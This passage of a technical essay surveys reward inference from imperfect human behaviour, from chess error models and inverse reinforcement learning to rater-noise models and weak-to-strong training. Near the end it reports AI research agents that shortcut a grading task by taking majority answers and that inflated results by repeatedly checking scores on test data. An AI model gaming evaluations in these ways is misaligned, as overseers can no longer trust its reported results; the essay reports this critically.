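With four possibilities, 25 percent is no better than guessing. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under every reward function. The other two left the road to overtake when they valued speed enough. That is worse driving, but an observer can learn more about the reward function from it.

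### Learning the errors from data

A designer who doesn't know which biases people have could try to learn the planner from their behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators in grid mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One demonstrator was optimal and another looked only a short way ahead. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of these foresaw its own temptations. Of the last two, one was overconfident and the other underconfident about where its moves would take it. Each demonstrator also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

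To get around the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes. They then added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the rewards in some mazes are known. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning in 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and this method used no known rewards. They started with a network trained on optimal behaviour, then adjusted that network and the inferred rewards together.

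The table gives the reward earned by planning perfectly for the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
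| Exact planner, no learning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the demonstrators' biases from known rewards was the best method overall. It scored about 4 points higher than the 85.7 a designer could have averaged by knowing only whether the demonstrators were noisy and picking the better standard assumption for each group. For the demonstrators without noise, replacing the neural network with an exact planner added 9 points, even though the planner ignored the biases most of them had. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them.

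Removing the near-optimal start from the method without known rewards cut its score from 86.4 to 2.6 percent. The network could still fit the demonstrators' behaviour, but nothing guided it towards the right goals.

### How accurate the model has to be

Any model of human error will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small mistake in such a model can distort the inferred reward. They measured the mistake by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a move predictor, this is the part of the expected log loss that a better model could remove.

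In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of human behavior can make the inferred reward badly wrong. A proof for tasks with a continuous range of actions shows that, for any model and any set of demonstrations, a hypothetical person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

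Their favourable result covers people whose choices respond smoothly to what they want. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then on average over possible sets of demonstrations

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}$$

where $c$ is larger when the probability of a person's actions depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's divergence from real behaviour halves this limit. The condition roughly requires that an action that loses appeal as a reward parameter rises never regains it. That sounds natural, but the paper gives a simple navigation task where it fails. The result also takes for granted that one reward fits the data best, so it applies only after some other assumption has separated the goal from the errors.

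Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players often crashed before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model in stages from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players. However, the pad's position was the only unknown, and the imitation was based on play in the same game.

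### What newer work has changed

The largest advance since then has been learning from tasks with known rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the 2019 maze benchmark, this came close to the maximum and matched or beat the older method for every kind of demonstrator. It largely solves the problem of inaccurate neural planners, at least in small mazes.

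The method also worked when the behaviour was consistently wrong. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its real target. The system still learned to reach the target, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the target. Training with the true reward gave 0.96. The network had learned from tasks with known rewards that this arm's behaviour had to be read in reverse, which simplicity can't determine. But reaching 0.93 took 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 reward labels each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score was 0.50.

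Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method infers what people want as accurately as the behaviour allows, provided that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. This guarantee does not cover a network trained on one kind of mistake and then applied to another.

The impossibility result still stands, and recent theory mostly works around it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an expert who behaves optimally however the designer changes the environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) needs at least some players to be approximately optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that Boltzmann-style methods can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. These methods will always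 return a reward function, but it may not match what people want if they don't choose in the way the methods assume.

Even a correct model of a person's errors leaves some ambiguity about what they want. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't change if a reward function adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. An observer can't detect such bonuses, but they do little harm while the rules of the environment stay the same. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that a person's beliefs are also partly hidden. A player who gives up a rook may want to win and wrongly believe that the sacrifice forces checkmate.

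### Carrying an error model to a new goal

These results suggest that researchers could fit an error model to chess games, where they know the goal, and then use it to interpret behaviour in a task where they don't.

An error model can predict what a person would do with a different goal only if it takes the value of each option as an input. Maia can't do this, because it has only learned from the moves of people who were trying to win. The Boltzmann model, Regan and Haworth's model and the latent inference budget model can do it if an engine scores the moves for the new goal.

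A fitted $\beta$ is the least useful result to transfer from chess to other tasks. It is measured per pawn, so its value doesn't carry over to a task with different units. And if the new rewards can be of any size, $\beta$ has no effect on which goals look most likely, because the predicted choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the rewards. The pattern of errors could be more informative, for instance about how far ahead people look before they stop.

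That pattern of errors would have to stay the same in both tasks, but it isn't very stable even within chess. Regan's estimates for the same players varied widely with the difficulty of the position, and time pressure and air quality also change how often people err. Some errors come from habits that exist only in chess, such as a liking for giving check. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb for each.

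*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports the closest test with real people. Seven people steered through a grid in which the colours of the squares determined the reward, using controls that sometimes slipped. Each person worked with five reward functions in turn. The researchers fitted $\beta$ to the person's choices under four of them and used it to infer the fifth. With demonstrations, the fitted $\beta$ gave more accurate inferences than the default of $\beta = 1$. It made no difference with comparisons between two paths, because people answered those almost perfectly. The best $\beta$ for a person can therefore depend on whether they are demonstrating or rating.

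Their simulations suggest that such a transfer depends partly on whether the fitted $\beta$ is stable across reward functions. It was nearly the same for every reward function when the simulated people were short-sighted, but it varied more when they were strongly optimistic, and then fitting it was no better than using the default. A stable $\beta$ wasn't always enough, because when people were extremely short-sighted, many different rewards explained their behaviour about equally well.

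This is encouraging evidence that an error model can transfer between goals within one task. It gives little support for applying a chess error model to something like medical decisions, because only the rewards changed, while the grid, the controls and the people stayed the same.

### Hiding the objective of recorded games

Chess variants would allow a harder test in which researchers still know the right answer. Antichess is a poor choice because captures are mandatory, so the legal moves alone would reveal the aim. Lichess offers King of the Hill, where a player can win by moving their king to one of the four central squares, and Three-check, where a player can win by giving check three times. The pieces in both variants move as they do in ordinary chess.

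Researchers could fit an error model to the ordinary chess games of people who also play one of these variants. They would remove the names and results from the variant games and cut off the last moves, since games that always end when a king reaches the centre would reveal the goal. For each goal on a list, an engine would score the legal moves, and the error model would use those scores to calculate how likely the recorded moves were under that goal. The list should include checkmate, the variants' goals, their opposites and some goals that nobody was playing for.

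Given thousands of moves, almost any model in which people favour their own goals would probably identify the right goal, so the useful measure is how many moves a model needs. The transferred model should need fewer than a Boltzmann model with a default $\beta$, and not many more than a model fitted to the variant with its goal revealed. If the transferred model gave a wrong goal more probability as moves were added, that would be strong evidence that the errors don't carry over to the variant.

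Players in ordinary chess can also have a subtler hidden goal. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament should value a draw almost as highly as a win. Researchers could try to infer from the moves alone how much the player values a draw, then check the answer against the standings.

The engine's task would be easier in simpler games. *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024) includes games that differ only in the winning condition, such as four in a row where diagonal lines don't count or where only diagonals count. Collins and colleagues recorded people playing such games against each other. But the players were new to the games, so the error model would have to come from other unfamiliar games.

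Nobody appears to have published an experiment that hides the objective of recorded human games and recovers it with an error model fitted elsewhere. Some studies come close. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) trained a small language model on chess moves, leaving out the sentence that named checkmate as the goal, and concluded that the model learned the goal from the games. But the records marked every checkmate with a special sign, and the study had no model of human error. In *Teach Me What You Want to Play* (2020), a robot learned 50 made-up winning patterns for Connect Four, but a person showed it each pattern and answered its questions. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) inferred people's motives from how they played complex video games, on the usual assumption that their actions served to maximise some reward.

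## Applying the chess measures to human raters

Chatbot developers learn much of what people want by asking raters to compare answers. They usually have no way to check a rater's choice as an engine checks a chess move, so they rely on a simple model of how raters err. Several findings from chess suggest where that model is wrong.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A neural network then processes the conversation with each answer separately and outputs a single number, the answer's reward (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). The predicted chance that the rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the Boltzmann model for two options with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published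 it in 1952. If one answer has a reward of 2.0 and the other 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 82 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable.

*PEBS* (2026) points out that standard training pools everyone's comparisons and ignores who made them. It therefore assumes that all raters share one noise level and that the chance of an error depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose the true gap is 2 in both medical and legal comparisons. The medical raters are careful and choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, while the legal raters are half as reliable ($\beta = 0.5$) and choose it 73 percent of the time. The reward model will learn a gap of 2 for medicine but only 1 for law, as if the legal answers were closer in quality.

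The noise level in chess play varies between players and, for the same player, with conditions. Regan and Haworth had to fit different parameters for each player rating, and Künn and colleagues found that the same players made more serious errors on evenings with polluted air.

The gap in quality doesn't determine the error rate either. Biswas found that even players rated about 2700 missed the best move far more often when its strength showed only late in an engine's search. A rater may likewise spot a wrong number in the first line of an answer and miss an equally serious flaw in the twentieth step of a proof.

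The Bradley-Terry model, like any Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$, always makes the better option the more likely choice. Regan's three-parameter model also allows positions where an inferior move is the most popular. If most raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one, the reward model will learn that the wrong answer is better, and hiring more raters won't help.

Chess players share a goal, so chess can't test the assumption that everyone values the same things, which may not hold for raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters' preferences differ, comparisons of two answers can't reveal how those preferences are distributed. Learning the distribution requires rankings of at least three answers.

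Choosing a move is also a different task from judging one. The closest chess evidence is Anderson and colleagues' quiz, in which people had to spot other players' blunders.

### When the better rater looks worse

Raters differ both in skill and in how difficult their assigned comparisons are. Suppose two raters each judge 100 items with known answers.

| Rater | Easy items right | Hard items right | Overall |
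|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% of 90 | 50% of 10 | 86.0% |
| B | 98% of 10 | 70% of 90 | 72.8% |

B is better on both kinds of item but scores 13 points lower overall. If both had judged equal numbers of easy and hard items, B would have scored 84 percent and A 70 percent. A developer who sends the hardest comparisons to the best raters would create this pattern.

The mistake gets worse if the developer uses the overall scores to settle disagreements. A rater's vote is usually weighted by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the rater's accuracy, so A gets a weight of 1.82 and B gets 0.98. When the two disagree on a hard item, the developer accepts A's answer, even though A is guessing and B is right in 70 percent of these disagreements.

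Guid and Bratko had the same problem with Capablanca, who tended to play simpler positions, and they solved it by comparing the champions as if they had all faced the same mix of simple and complex positions. Rating tasks rarely come with a measure of difficulty like blunder potential, so developers have to estimate difficulty from the ratings themselves.

### Estimating skill and difficulty together

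In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons, where the possible answers are the first response, the second or a tie. Each rater $j$ has a table of error rates, in which $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the chance that the rater answers $k$ when the right answer is $t$. Given these tables, the probability that $t$ is the right answer for item $i$ is

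$$P(t \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer and $\pi_t$ is how common $t$ is overall. The program then recalculates every table from these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time prefer the first response, and one who is right 95 percent of the time prefers the second. If ties are impossible and both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the second response, which lost the vote, has an 89 percent chance of being better.

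*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation. With three ratings per item and twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right, their method recovered 88.2 percent of the right answers and majority voting recovered 81.2 percent. Without the two bad raters, the lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

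Huang and colleagues write that the method doesn't unfairly penalise people who judged many ambiguous comparisons. But it uses a single table per rater for all items, with no term for difficulty. Even if it recovered every right answer in the two-rater example, it would still give A an accuracy of 86 percent and B 72.8 percent.

A later model called GLAD does include difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the chance that rater $m$ is right about item $i$:

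$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_m \beta_i)}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. When GLAD is fitted to the example with the right answers known, it estimates B's ability at about twice A's. However, as long as $\beta_i$ is positive, the model assumes that competent raters do no worse than guessing, even on the hardest items. GLAD therefore can't represent an item that fools most competent raters, or one like Anderson and colleagues' skill-anomalous endgames, where stronger players do worse.

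Some versions for preference data add each rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two, where $\Delta$ is the gap in quality:

$$P_{\text{flip}} = q\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad P_{\text{scaled}} = \sigma(\alpha\Delta)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, both models give an 80 percent chance of choosing the better answer at a gap of 2. At a gap of 6, the flip model gives 90 percent and the scaled model gives 99 percent. Chess players make both of the kinds of error that these models describe. The flip model suits lapses of attention, which happen however obvious the right answer is, and the scaled model suits raters who misjudge quality slightly.

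*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand emotions, estimates each rater's reliability and the items' scores together. It warns that the reliability is a model-based estimate, not a measured accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method sorts items into a few classes, and *AGORA* (2026) points out that if quality is continuous, the method's assumptions are wrong and some error remains no matter how many items are rated.

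All these methods need several people to judge the same items. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that telling how reliable a comparison is requires repeated ratings or further assumptions. The methods also share ILEED's weakness of treating agreement as evidence of being right. Huang and colleagues go further and give comparisons more weight in training when reliable raters agree, so a mistake that every rater makes would get the full weight.

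### What studies of raters have found

Raters often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and was equally likely to report it each time, the chance of reporting it would be about 80 percent, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Choices were less consistent when people had called one answer only slightly better. This supports the Bradley-Terry assumption that errors become more common as the gap in quality between two answers narrows, though that gap may not be the only cause.

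Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings don't express a preference, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, but there was no independent standard to show that the new verdicts were better.

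Experts agreed more than non-experts in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where people labelled techniques of social influence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored about 0.40 with each other and 0.51 with their own earlier labels, compared with 0.29 and 0.39 for non-experts. Raters can agree and still be wrong, and even the experts' agreement was low.

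Raters' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check AI suggestions that contained planted errors. They corrected 82 percent of the spelling errors but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the labelling rules. People can be very accurate when the task is easy. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), the majority of three raters agreed with the answer key on 147 of 152 comparisons about long videos, using an interface that found the relevant moments and underlined the differences between answers.

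In chess, slow moves are worse because players spend longer on positions they find hard. Raters in two studies didn't show this pattern. In *Bias in the Loop*, people spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they got it right or wrong, and those who spent more time overall were more accurate. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling tweets. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but speed was unrelated to whether they agreed.

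How raters read may be more informative than how long they take. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers. Going back and forth may be the closest equivalent to a chess player's long pause.

### Predicting one rater's choices

The nearest counterpart to Maia's models of single players is *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained raters, who compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either answer or neither. The researchers then showed a language model a few of one rater's judgements and asked it to predict others by the same rater. Some examples included the rater's spoken explanation, recorded while the rater watched a replay of the session.

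| Prediction method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Same model, eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The last row shows the recommended set-up. He and colleagues chose it from 64 using the same judgements on which they report its results, so those results probably overstate how well it predicts. Averaged over all the set-ups, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the person's most common answer.

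A harder test is to predict the judgements on which a person disagreed with the majority. The model got 37 percent of these right for harmlessness and 36 percent for helpfulness. He and colleagues count this as evidence that it captured something individual, because a prediction based on the majority would always be wrong on these judgements. But random guessing would get 33 percent right.

This falls well short of what the chess models achieve. Maia matches about half of people's moves, though a position usually has dozens of legal ones. However, its versions for single players needed thousands of games each, while each rater here made only 100 judgements per task. No rater repeated a judgement, so nobody knows how predictable the raters are.

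### Substitutes for an engine

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a final answer or run code against tests. Such checks don't exist for most requests, and even where they do, a rater can pass them without good judgement. AI agents found ways to do this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it didn't need to assess the solutions. A rater could appear highly skilled by using the same method.

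An answer key can also be incomplete, even in chess. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) examined moves that their method had judged reliable but a puzzle collection marked as wrong. About two-thirds led to a winning checkmate, and Stockfish often scored them above the official solution.

Experts can supply answers where no program can, but they don't always agree. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), experts judging whether answers were correct were unanimous 61 percent of the time, and 75 percent after the researchers improved the instructions, so part of the disagreement came from the instructions. Keeping only unanimous cases would remove many of the hard ones, and unanimous experts can still share a misconception.

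A stronger AI model can judge everything cheaply, but its preferences may differ from those of the people it is judging. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that the ratings of strong models such as GPT-5.4 correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. In *PlaylistEval*, model judges, unlike people, favoured an answer because of its position on the page.

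Guid and Bratko showed that a fallible engine can still rank players correctly if its errors are independent of theirs. A difference between the judge's preferences and people's isn't an independent error. Suppose that in 30 percent of comparisons people prefer the shorter answer and the judge prefers the longer one, and that they agree on the rest. Scored against the judge, a rater who reports people's preferences perfectly would get 70 percent, and one who has learned to imitate the judge would get 100 percent.

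### A strong student with a weak teacher

If AI models become better than their raters, as engines are better than chess players, developers will have to train them with labels that are often wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by using a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with the right answers, then had it choose the first move in another 50,000. A larger model learned from those choices, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the right answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

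$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on right answers. If the teacher solves 30 percent of puzzles, the student 40 percent and the ceiling is 60 percent, a third of the gap has been recovered.

The students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, which had already learned chess from games by players rated 1800 or higher. Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, worked better than having a small model teach a much larger one directly. When the task was to predict raters' comparisons of chatbot answers, the students usually recovered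 only about 10 percent of the gap.

The small models' mistakes differ from people's in ways that could help or hurt the student. Each label was the teacher's most probable move, so the teacher would always give the same answer to the same puzzle. People are less consistent, and a student can average out random errors. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues replaced the teacher's errors with random ones at the same rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

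But people also share mistakes, and a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting them. In another test, the researchers wrote the weak label into each question, so the student could copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, but Burns and colleagues used no human teachers and warn that this may not hold when the teacher is human. They suggest checking the results with labels from eight-year-olds.

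### Later weak-to-strong results

Uzunoğlu and colleagues returned to chess puzzles and filtered the weak labels. A small network, trained on puzzles with known answers, uses the teacher's internal state to estimate whether the teacher's move is right. The student then learns only from the moves rated most likely to be right. With one of the teachers, 95 percent of those moves were correct. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, and its last column shows the result of applying Burns and colleagues' formula to the filtered labels.

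| Student | Teacher | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Right answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 52% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 113% |

In the Qwen3 results, every model scored zero before training, which suggests that part of what the students learned was how to write an answer. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students. For both reasons, the students' improvement under a teacher that solved only 7 percent of the puzzles may be less remarkable than it looks.

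Preferring easy items can leave a student weak on hard ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that removing wrong labels can have this effect. When Burns and colleagues earlier trained models only on easy puzzles with right answers, the models improved overall, but not on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

Another approach is to combine several teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learned how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gave the best one the most weight, even though the best teacher wasn't identified in advance.

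Wen and colleagues worked on comparisons of chatbot answers, the task closest to human rating. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine AI agents then recovered 97 percent in five days, but they could check their score on the test data without limit, which probably inflated the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in programming.

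One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent, resembles Dawid and Skene's. It estimates the teacher's error rate separately for each comparison, using signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the stronger model agrees. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They think the stronger model's preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct the labels.
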